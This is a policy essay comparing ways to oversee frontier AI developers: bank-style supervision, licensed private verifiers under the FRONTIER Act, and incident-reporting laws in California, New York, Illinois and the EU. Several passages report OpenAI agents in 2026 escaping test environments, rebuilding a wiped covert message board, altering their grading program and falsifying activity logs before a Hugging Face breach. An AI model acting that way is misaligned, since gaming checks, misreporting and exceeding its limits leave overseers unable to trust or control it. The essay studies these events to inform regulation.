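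Officials cannot write a precise rule about something that nobody can measure, and this strengthens the case for supervision, as its supporters say. But the lack of measurement also weakens the supervisor's position. A bank supervisor can compare a bank's estimate of its losses with decades of other estimates, but when a safety team tells an AI supervisor that a model's behaviour in a test was harmless, she may have only her own opinion to set against theirs.

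Full-time study would still help with facts that the company knows and the regulator doesn't, and it might eventually help with the others too. Eisenbach and colleagues note that what supervisors learn about industry practice helps the Federal Reserve write better rules, and an AI agency would badly need that knowledge.

The events before the Hugging Face breach fit the premise that danger can develop between checks. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that nobody at OpenAI grasped the wider significance of the May warning signs until an audit in July. At one point the company rebuilt the service that the agents had been misusing and wiped the message board they used to communicate. Within days of the tests restarting, the agents had built another message board. A quarterly report at the end of June might have mentioned none of this, because the staff who would have written it did not yet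 think it important.

A supervisor might not have done better. "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" would have been an excellent question for the on-call staff who let the test continue after the June alert, but she could have asked it only if she had heard about the alert. Even people with full access and more technical knowledge had missed its significance for weeks.

A supervisor's chances of noticing the problem depend partly on what had gone wrong. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a statement from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body set up by the UN General Assembly, gives two explanations for the incident. The more immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, which a competent inspector could well have noticed. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to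 adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. A supervisor would have known no more about this than the company did.

Continuous monitoring is also of limited use if the response takes years. Of the 1,340 matters requiring attention in the table, about half were still open in November 2014, after an average of 1.7 years. Those that companies had resolved had taken an average of 1.4 years. A bank may still be using the same method for valuing loans after that long, but an AI developer would probably have replaced the model, and perhaps its successor too. An AI supervisor would therefore need to keep in constant contact with developers, as the New York Fed does with banks, but get problems resolved faster.

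**Stakes and cost.** Suppose the government assigned a team of 21, the New York Fed's combined average, to each of five developers. If each of these 105 people cost $400,000 a year, including office space and equipment, supervision would cost $42 million a year. The developers could pay this through fees, as companies in supervised industries often do. Supervision would be worth the money if it reduced the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by at least about 1 in 2,400. If delayed launches and extra work for the companies raised the full cost to $1 billion a year, the reduction would have to be at least 1 in 100.

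Anyone who thinks that frontier AI could cause a disaster on that scale will probably find the first figure easy to accept. The second is harder to accept. In both cases, the benefit comes from reducing the risk, so even a very large danger does not justify an expensive supervisor who would do nothing to lessen it. The calculation cannot show how much a supervisor would lessen it.

The easiest premise to defend at present is that there are few companies to supervise. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate by company would give supervisors a short list. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to set up a standing oversight team modelled on the Federal Reserve's. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would apply this only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent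 at least $100 million on training in the past year. Only a handful of companies currently meet both conditions.

The list may get longer, because training a model of any given ability tends to become cheaper and more companies may reach a level that now seems dangerous. ARI expects that the government could keep its expertise but would probably run out of capacity to examine every developer continuously. It would then let accredited private firms take on some of the work. Some models would also fall outside the arrangement. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, the supervisor no longer has a company to work inside.

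Even if all five premises hold, banking and nuclear power show only that a government can run close supervision for decades. Separate evidence is needed to show that it has made the two industries safer. A form of regulation can exist for bad reasons. Nuclear accidents are rare but terrifying, and governments may have put inspectors in power stations as much to reassure voters as to reduce the danger. Strong powers do not guarantee success either. Swiss supervisors had worried about Credit Suisse for years before it collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

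### The legal design

Wills would first have the law forbid developers from carrying out certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. A company planning such a training run would have to come forward before starting it, even if officials could not prove that the model was dangerous or did not know that it existed.

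This approach deals with the circular problem Kwon and Casper described, in which officials need facts they cannot yet demand. It also covers the in-house models that Hadfield's register might miss. Its weak point is the threshold, because a developer could train just below it and someone would have to keep revising the figure.

Once a developer had submitted to supervision, it would send in regular reports on its activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could then ask for more about anything that worried them, read internal documents, interview employees at any level and observe meetings. They would learn of a sudden improvement in a model's abilities before anyone else outside the company, and could see how the company's own staff were using the model.

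As a rule of thumb, supervisors should also examine the evidence that the company's own safety team relies on, or ought to. This would include logs of what models had done, with customers' identities removed, and the reasoning that many models write out as they work through a problem. Supervisors might test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests and so gives a better idea of what the model can do. If tools for inspecting a model's internal workings became reliable, supervisors would want those results too. They might occasionally need the training data, for instance if they suspected tampering. They would seldom need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

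Specialist supervisors could not check everything themselves, and bank supervisors don't try to. The Federal Reserve leaves banks responsible for finding and managing their own risks, and concentrates on whether they have a sound process for doing so. An AI supervisor could start the same way, by asking who reviews test results and whether that person can stop a launch. If a result looked surprisingly good, the supervisor's own staff could repeat the test.

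Supervisors would use mild powers first. Wills expects that early on they would mostly pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to the model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence. Under the proposal in his full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), they could also prohibit or undo a release. They might delay a model so that institutions on which public safety depends could prepare. The company alone now usually decides when a risky model is ready, but under this design an official would share that decision on the public's behalf.

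### When nothing else would do

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills says that governments should use supervision to regulate businesses only if no other approach could achieve their aim, the aim matters more than the dangers of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve that aim. He believes that frontier AI meets all three conditions, because no other form of regulation would reduce the risks while preserving the benefits of innovation.

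The claim that nothing else would work is the hardest to defend, since lawmakers have barely tried the alternatives. It also seems too broad. A duty to report unauthorised actions within 15 days might work well without any discretion, in which case his own condition would rule out using supervisors for it. The claim is much more convincing for questions that nobody has turned into a rule, such as whether a strange test result should delay a launch or whether a model is safe enough for the whole company to use.

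Whether supervision works depends largely on who does it. Wills hopes that some people will accept lower pay for the chance to serve the public and make decisions that matter. If too few do, the government will have officials with wide powers who cannot follow the conversations they are entitled to join. Supervision would then be poor even if the rules were also inadequate.

### Selected evidence and stolen secrets

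A supervisor sees a company largely through documents the company has written and staff it has chosen to bring to meetings. Finance firms commonly have to keep business conversations on company systems, where supervisors can read them later, but traders can still talk in person without leaving a record. Twenty officials cannot review everything that thousands of employees do, so even an honest company has to summarise, and whoever decides what goes into the summary may leave out an engineer's two-line note without meaning to deceive.

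Supporters reply that this problem is worse for every other kind of regulator. An agency that relies on standard reports sees only what the company has selected. A supervisor can compare the company's summary with the original log, ask a junior engineer the question that a manager has already answered, and look at how a rival handled the same problem. If she catches the company hiding something, she can make the next year very difficult for it.

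This reply is right about what the regulator can find out, but it leaves out the help outsiders can give when reports are public. They cannot correct a false statement made in a private meeting. After a year with a company, a supervisor may also trust its account more than she should, simply because the company is familiar to her.

AI models can falsify the records a supervisor relies on, a difficulty that bank supervisors do not face. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in July the OpenAI agents altered the program that was grading them and falsified their own activity logs. The company might therefore hand over its complete records in good faith and still mislead the supervisor. The supervisor would need to know which logs a model could have changed and prefer those kept by a separate system.

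The other objection, which Wills acknowledges, is that supervisors' access to company information could make them a target for hackers. If a foreign government or a criminal group stole a frontier model's weights, it could run the model without the developer's safeguards. A government agency holding copies of five developers' weights would be a very attractive target, and might be easier to break into than the developers.

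The obvious precaution is for supervisors to inspect the model at the developer's offices, on the developer's machines, and take away only their conclusions, so that the agency never holds a copy. This would reverse the recent trend in banking supervision. In the ten years before 2014, the New York Fed's teams for the largest companies spent roughly 90 per cent of their hours at the banks they supervised. By 2014 this had fallen to about 55 per cent, because the teams could access the banks' systems remotely and the Fed wanted them to work more closely with one another and think more independently. AI supervisors could handle ordinary meetings and paperwork from their own offices, but would have to travel for the most sensitive work.

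Supervisors' written findings could be stolen even if the weights stay on site. To compare developers, an agency has to bring its findings together, and a file listing the security weaknesses of all five would be worth stealing. The agency could keep each team's findings separate, so that a thief would get only one company's secrets, but then it might not notice that three developers had the same weakness in their test environments.

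## Proposals that combine rules and judgement

A government can use different methods for different tasks, or change its method over time. It can collect incident reports on a fixed form while leaving release decisions to specialists. It can also let specialists work case by case for some years and then turn their better practices into rules. Most detailed proposals for frontier AI take one of these two approaches.

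### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues propose that lawmakers begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and that rules replace many of these as good practice emerges. Regulators and independent outsiders would closely watch how each developer interpreted the principles, and the regulator would urgently hire people who could tell a good interpretation from a bad one. If a government passed the principles but never hired these people, developers would end up regulating themselves.

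To decide how specific a requirement can be, they ask how well people understand the risk and whether it is clear what conduct would reduce it. They also ask how much companies need legal certainty and how far the companies' interests differ from the public's. To decide whether the legislature, the regulator or a body that writes voluntary technical standards should fill in the detail, they ask who has the expertise, who can revise the text quickly and who would gain from weak requirements.

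They applied these questions to nine safety practices that the UK government listed in 2023, and placed reporting to the government near the rules end of the range from rules to principles. Officials already know roughly what categories of information they need, and many developers publish "model cards", short documents describing a model's abilities and limits. Developers also have commercial reasons to disclose less than the public needs, so a vague duty would produce vague reports. The comparison of the costs of rules and principles also favoured rules for incident reports.

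Schuett and colleagues favour regulating tests for dangerous abilities mainly through principles. A model may have an ability that it does not show when simply asked, so testers have to draw it out by giving the model tools, rewording the request or training it a little further. The best technique varies by model, and the developer's own staff usually know most about it. Schuett and colleagues would therefore require adequate testing, perhaps adding that outsiders must take part and that the results must inform release decisions. They think even voluntary standards should not yet prescribe a detailed method.

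Security falls in between. The right safeguards depend on how a company has built its systems, and attacks aimed at AI are new. But national security agencies know a great deal about how foreign governments steal secrets, and experts have already written fairly prescriptive guidance.

Much of this rests on the assumption that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. That is plausible for security, where an inspector can recognise an unlocked door without knowing how to design a lock. It is less plausible for tests of dangerous abilities. If nobody can say what an adequate test looks like, an official may not recognise one when a developer presents it. Schuett and colleagues would let officials call in independent experts, but those experts would face the same difficulty.

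They also acknowledge that regulation sometimes develops in the other direction. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules and loosened them from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and came to seem overly burdensome. But the US military had developed nuclear technology, so those regulators began with more expertise than the industry. AI regulators have less expertise than the industry, which is a reason to expect that they would write poor rules if they began with detailed ones.

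### Checking the company's own plan

One way to apply a broad principle is to require each developer to write a safety framework, which an examiner then checks. ARI divides this check into compliance assurance, which covers whether the company does what its framework promises, and adequacy assurance, which covers whether those promises are good enough. The company that reviewed only "significant" security events would pass the compliance check but might fail the adequacy check.

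A framework covers a whole company, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should use company size to decide which companies need one. They begin with the problems that arise when the law selects models instead. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more computing power after the user asks a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

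Even counting the operations is difficult. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a training run that failed halfway, and lawmakers would have to decide whether that computing counts.

If lawmakers instead regulated a model only once its developer found that it had a dangerous ability, the developer would have a reason not to look for one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that a rule about models would not cover. A company might guard a valuable algorithm so carelessly that a foreign government steals it, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish an internal check on its managers. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each was below the rule's threshold.

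One proposal compares AI developers with drug manufacturers and banks. American law regulates medicines product by product, which is sensible because a manufacturer's later conduct rarely makes a pill riskier once it has left the factory. The law regulates much of finance company by company because a bank can quickly make a safe product dangerous through mismanagement. An AI developer is more like a bank in this respect, because it keeps running and altering its models after release.

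As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. Legislators can follow spending more easily than training methods, and the list of big spenders changes more slowly than the list of leading models.

The drawback is that spending measures a company's size, not the danger of its work. A laboratory that reproduced a dangerous model for $200 million would not be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the government has few experts and should use them where the most capable systems are. That argument holds only while the most capable systems are also the most expensive to develop. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want to abandon other kinds of regulation, and a law could add a separate rule for cheaper models with a known danger.

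### Private specialists with a state licence

If the government cannot hire enough people to judge frameworks, it could license private specialists to do it. Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify that a developer had met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over customers' misuse of its models. Ball doubts that a central regulator could keep up with companies that change their models almost weekly. He proposes that several private bodies compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

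Whether developers would join depends on how much they expect lawsuits to cost them. Suppose certification costs a company $20 million a year. If it expects misuse claims to cost an average of $100 million a year, it is better off joining. If courts rarely hold developers responsible and it expects to pay only $5 million, it is better off staying out. The scheme would therefore attract few developers if liability law were weak, which is when the public would most need another safeguard.

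Competition between certifiers might produce better methods, but it might also reward the most lenient certifier. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. Another drawback is that somebody harmed by a customer of a certified developer could lose the right to sue the only party able to pay. But certification for customer misuse would not have protected OpenAI from a claim over the Hugging Face breach, because no customer misused anything.

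When Ball wrote the paper he was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit organisation that promotes private verification of AI. A compulsory form of the idea is now before Congress in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. The bill combines rules and judgement in layers:

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
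| Any that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| "Large": also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor each year to check compliance |
| "Very large": over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

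A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers, which are called *independent verification organisations*, or IVOs. To obtain a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. It could then demand unredacted records and interview staff, and its work would cover internal deployment as well as released models. It would report at least every six months, and more often if it judged that the risk required it.

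The IVO would have to decide whether the company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the likelihood and size of both. This principle has very little detail. Suppose two IVOs agree that a model will bring $5 billion in benefits and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. One thinks the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, so the expected harm is $1 billion and the model passes. The other puts the chance at 1 in 100, which raises the expected harm to $10 billion, and fails the model. There is no established method for determining which IVO is right.

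The bill holds IVOs to account mainly through their licences. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to meet the test, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Fathom (2026) praises this arrangement because competing IVOs could keep improving their methods while the government dropped those whose work proved inadequate. But people harmed by a catastrophe could sue an IVO only with clear and convincing proof that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, so an IVO that was merely careless would owe them nothing. ARI thinks that verifiers should lose any such protection once the public depends on their work.

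The bill is also weak on problems that are serious but not yet emergencies. If an IVO reports that a developer's definition of a security incident is too narrow, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the IVO then has a week to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for withholding access or failing to respond, but lists none for responding on time and refusing to change anything. Later regulations could make some corrections compulsory. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close such gaps early.

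### Who can stop a model

The US government has already held back models without a settled test for when to do so. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. The proposals in Congress would put a test into law, but they differ on who would apply it and whether officials would need a court's approval before acting.

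Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could immediately suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to federal court. No other part of the federal government could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds.

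Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would give officials less power. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

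ARI would let named senior officials stop a model immediately, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

A group of senators is drafting another bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report that it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests.

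| Proposal | Who judges the developer's safety measures | Who can block a model, and by what test | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | The Secretary of Commerce, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk; court review comes afterwards | Introduced; in committee |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without a licence | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk | Circulated in Congress; Anthropic promised to rewrite the part overriding state laws |
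| ARI's blueprint | The government | Named officials for 72 hours, then a court, on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | A proposal, not a bill |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Not agreed | The government, if it judges a model unsafe; companies can go to court | No published text as of 14 September |

None of these proposals is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a December floor vote was possible. The bill would replace much of the frontier safety law that California, New York and Illinois have passed, so its progress matters to companies already complying with that law.

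The FRONTIER Act's test of "imminent" catastrophic risk may be easier to meet than the word suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident. Read literally, the Secretary would need to find only that the risk exists today, even if any disaster is years away. A court might well read "imminent" more strictly. ARI's test is harder to satisfy because it refers to present or imminent *harm*.

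The choice between the two readings could have mattered before the Hugging Face breach. A Secretary who knew in June that models skilled at hacking were getting out of their test environment might have had grounds to act under the literal reading. The stricter reading would have required her to show that a disaster was close, at a time when OpenAI's own on-call staff thought the test could continue.

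For this reason, the powers a regulator has before an emergency probably matter more. ARI would require every developer to state in its framework the conditions under which it must stop. If the developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, further development or deployment would halt until they agreed. This would close the gap in the FRONTIER Act, but it has a serious drawback, because an official with a weak objection could hold up a valuable model for months.

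### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation is a well-known example of a regulator relying on specialists outside government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed selected employees of aircraft manufacturers to check that designs meet safety requirements. The manufacturers pay these employees, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they do this work.

Boeing's 737 MAX included software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot, based on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it before crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not fully understand the change.

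The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the findings of its investigation, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, in 2020. The committee found several instances in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on safety concerns. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also criticised FAA managers for sometimes siding with Boeing against the agency's own engineers.

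An IVO would be better placed than those employees, because it would be a separate organisation and could lose its licence for concealing a problem. The 737 MAX is therefore stronger evidence against letting a developer's own staff certify its models than against having licensed outsiders do so. It also does not show that delegation generally fails, since airliners became very safe during decades in which the FAA relied on delegation.

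An AI regulator could also stop understanding what it has delegated. The FAA's delegation to Boeing worked badly for a new feature whose importance few people outside the company understood. Congress responded in 2020 by forbidding the FAA to delegate certain findings about critical design features until the agency had checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react. New features with poorly understood effects are common in frontier AI, so a similar restriction would leave much of the work to the government.

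ARI's blueprint fits this lesson better than the FRONTIER Act does. It would have government examiners carry out a share of the examinations permanently, even after private verifiers became established, so that officials could reproduce the verifiers' work. Only officials would judge whether a framework was adequate. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could read an IVO's unredacted findings and order another assessment, but an IVO would normally do that assessment too, and it would not reveal a blind spot that all the IVOs shared.

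### How to tell that practice has matured

A proposal to introduce rules later needs a way to tell when to introduce them. Schuett and colleagues would wait for best practices to emerge and for regulators to build up expertise, but they do not set a criterion for deciding when this has happened. Agreement among experts would be some evidence that a testing method is ready to be required, though experts can agree on a mistake. Stronger evidence would be that two teams testing the same model separately got the same result, and that models that did well in the test also caused fewer serious incidents in use. The method should also work on the next generation of models without a redesign.

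Methods for assessing severe risks are still immature. Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2024 that best practices for testing dangerous abilities did not exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the audits and severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law relied on methods that still did not exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously difficult to design.

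Companies' practices have not become steadily firmer either. ARI says that over the past two years each of the three leading developers has retreated from its safety commitments or worked around them. If regulators wait for industry practice to settle before writing a rule, developers have a reason to keep it from settling. Developers may also settle on whatever is cheapest, and a regulator that wrote that practice into law would be enforcing the industry's preference.

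The technology may never be stable for long enough to write rules that last. One new kind of model undermined the computing threshold in SB 1047, and a dangerous-capability test could go out of date in the same way. If rules keep going out of date, close oversight would become permanent, and the government would have to keep recruiting specialists and guarding against capture for decades. "Principles first" would then amount to the supervision Wills argues for, with the same drawbacks.

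Lawmakers can reduce this problem by treating parts of the subject separately. They could fix the contents of an incident report now, revise a security rule every year and leave release decisions to judgement indefinitely. ARI proposes federal standards that are reviewed on a fixed cycle and never let the public's margin of safety fall below the level set in the previous cycle. This would stop developers from backsliding, but it assumes that officials can compare the safety of this year's models with last year's, and they have no agreed measure for doing so.

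A more modest safeguard would require the regulator to review each principle every two years and either turn it into a rule or publish its reasons for not doing so. If the regulator gave the same reasons at several reviews in a row, the legislature could fund supervision as a permanent function.

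## What reporting laws require and what they leave out

California and the European Union already require frontier developers to report to the government. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the relevant part of the EU's AI Act since August 2025. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws allow a first, limited test of whether standard reporting gives regulators the information they need.

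Legislators wanted the reports to be comparable. The preamble to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) says that developers' voluntary disclosures were inconsistent, and calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". New York's preamble is almost identical on this point. Yet the laws mostly require a document that each company designs for itself.

### Who must report what

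SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. These companies must report "critical safety incidents" and publish a few basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses.

Frontier developers with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year have further duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a model. Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. These large developers face fines if they fail to report. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents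 too, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they don't.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy most of this. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says all three laws use the same core template. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. Both states require developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and require large developers to file a statement identifying themselves. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, which no American law had done before, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

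The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a wider reach. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It sets no minimum revenue. Companies must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act leaves most of the detail on how to do this to a code of practice, which has a chapter on safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs.

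| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; attorney general for incidents | AI Office, part of the European Commission |
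| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Other regular reports | Quarterly summary on internal use | Quarterly summary; disclosure statement every two years | Quarterly summary; yearly disclosure statement; yearly audit | Framework; detailed report on each model placed on the market |
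| What the public sees | Framework; model reports; incident totals from 2027 | The same, with totals from 2028; list of large developers | The same, with totals from 2029; list of large developers; redacted audit | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What the regulator may demand beyond the reports | No specific power | May add reporting duties by regulation | Redacted audit report | Documents, information and access to the model |
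| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If a developer with worldwide revenue of $10 billion a year failed to report an incident, California could fine it at most $1 million, which is less than an hour's revenue, while the EU could fine it up to $300 million.

### Where the laws leave room for judgement

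The American laws leave most of the judgement to the developer. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it responds to incidents. The company must describe its approach to each topic, but the law does not say what the approach should be. One developer could treat a model as dangerous if it gives a novice any useful help with a biological weapon, and another only if it matches an expert. Both would comply, and an official could not tell from the two frameworks which company's models were riskier.

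New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten topics. That might give New York officials grounds to reject a vague framework, which would be harder to do in California.

A company that breaks its own framework breaks the law, which gives it a reason to promise little. If it promises to review every security alert within 24 hours, the state can fine it for taking 30, but the state would have trouble proving a violation if the company had only promised to review alerts "promptly".

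The developer also decides whether it has changed a model enough to need a new report, what to redact from published documents, and whether an event counts as a critical safety incident. It must keep the unredacted text for five years, but SB 53 does not expressly entitle officials to read it. A materially false statement is a violation unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

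California's Office of Emergency Services has much less freedom. It must review incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand logs, interview staff or test a model. It cannot require quarterly summaries, because a developer may choose another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the office in writing. New York's office must agree to any such change.

New York also lets its office consider extra reporting requirements, including on what happened after an incident. In California, another department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them. The annual review does not cover the definition of an incident, though that definition has caused the most trouble so far.

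Illinois brings in specialist auditors but limits what they assess. The auditor must see unredacted documents and report on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the part of the law on frameworks, model reports and risk summaries. In ARI's terms, this is compliance assurance and not adequacy assurance, so a company that follows a weak framework would pass. The duty to report incidents is in a separate part of the law, so an auditor would check it only indirectly, by looking at whether the company had followed the incident procedures in its own framework. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of suitable auditors at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may never have done an audit.

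### What the AI Office can ask for

European developers also exercise a good deal of judgement. Kwon and Casper explain that the code lets developers define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer must reassess a model when it has reasonable grounds to think its earlier safety case no longer holds, and the developer decides whether such grounds exist.

The AI Office, however, can challenge a developer's answer. Under the Act, it may require the developer to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to the source code. The Commission can then require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Refusing access or giving misleading answers can lead to fines.

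These powers come close to supervision as Wills defines it, since officials can choose what to examine and how to respond. But the Act does not require the AI Office to keep a team on each company all year, as the New York Fed does with banks. If the AI Office waited for reports and asked questions only after a scandal, it would have a supervisor's powers but know less about the companies than a supervisor would. The Commission could not use these powers until August 2026, so it is too early to judge how the AI Office will use them.

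### The first year in California

No official count of California's incident reports is due before January 2027. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law because they might contain information that would endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. An engineer who remembers an incident therefore cannot check whether her employer reported it, although the ability to make such checks is one of the main advantages claimed for standard reporting.

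The annual figures will combine incidents from all companies without naming any company. If the first total is six, outsiders will not know whether six companies had one incident each or one company had all six. They also will not be able to tell a safe year from one in which developers interpreted the definition of an incident narrowly.

What happened after the Hugging Face breach suggests that the definition is the bigger problem. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the breach fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting. A critical safety incident has to be one of four things:

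1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

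The first three categories require harm, and the second covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If a developer loses control of a model and it breaks into another company, the developer therefore does not have to report it as long as nobody is hurt and the model deceives no one. The fourth category arguably fit the OpenAI agents, which had falsified their own activity logs. But the company would have had to conclude that this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it could reasonably have concluded that it did not.

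The best-known AI incident of the year produced no compulsory report under the first American law on the subject, so officials have had to ask for information instead. At the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says that the inquiry covers the Hugging Face breach and other cybersecurity incidents involving the company, but does not mention SB 53.

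The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, and attorneys general from 15 states have jointly asked OpenAI about the breach, according to Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the results of a company review, which found that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of two federal agencies, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

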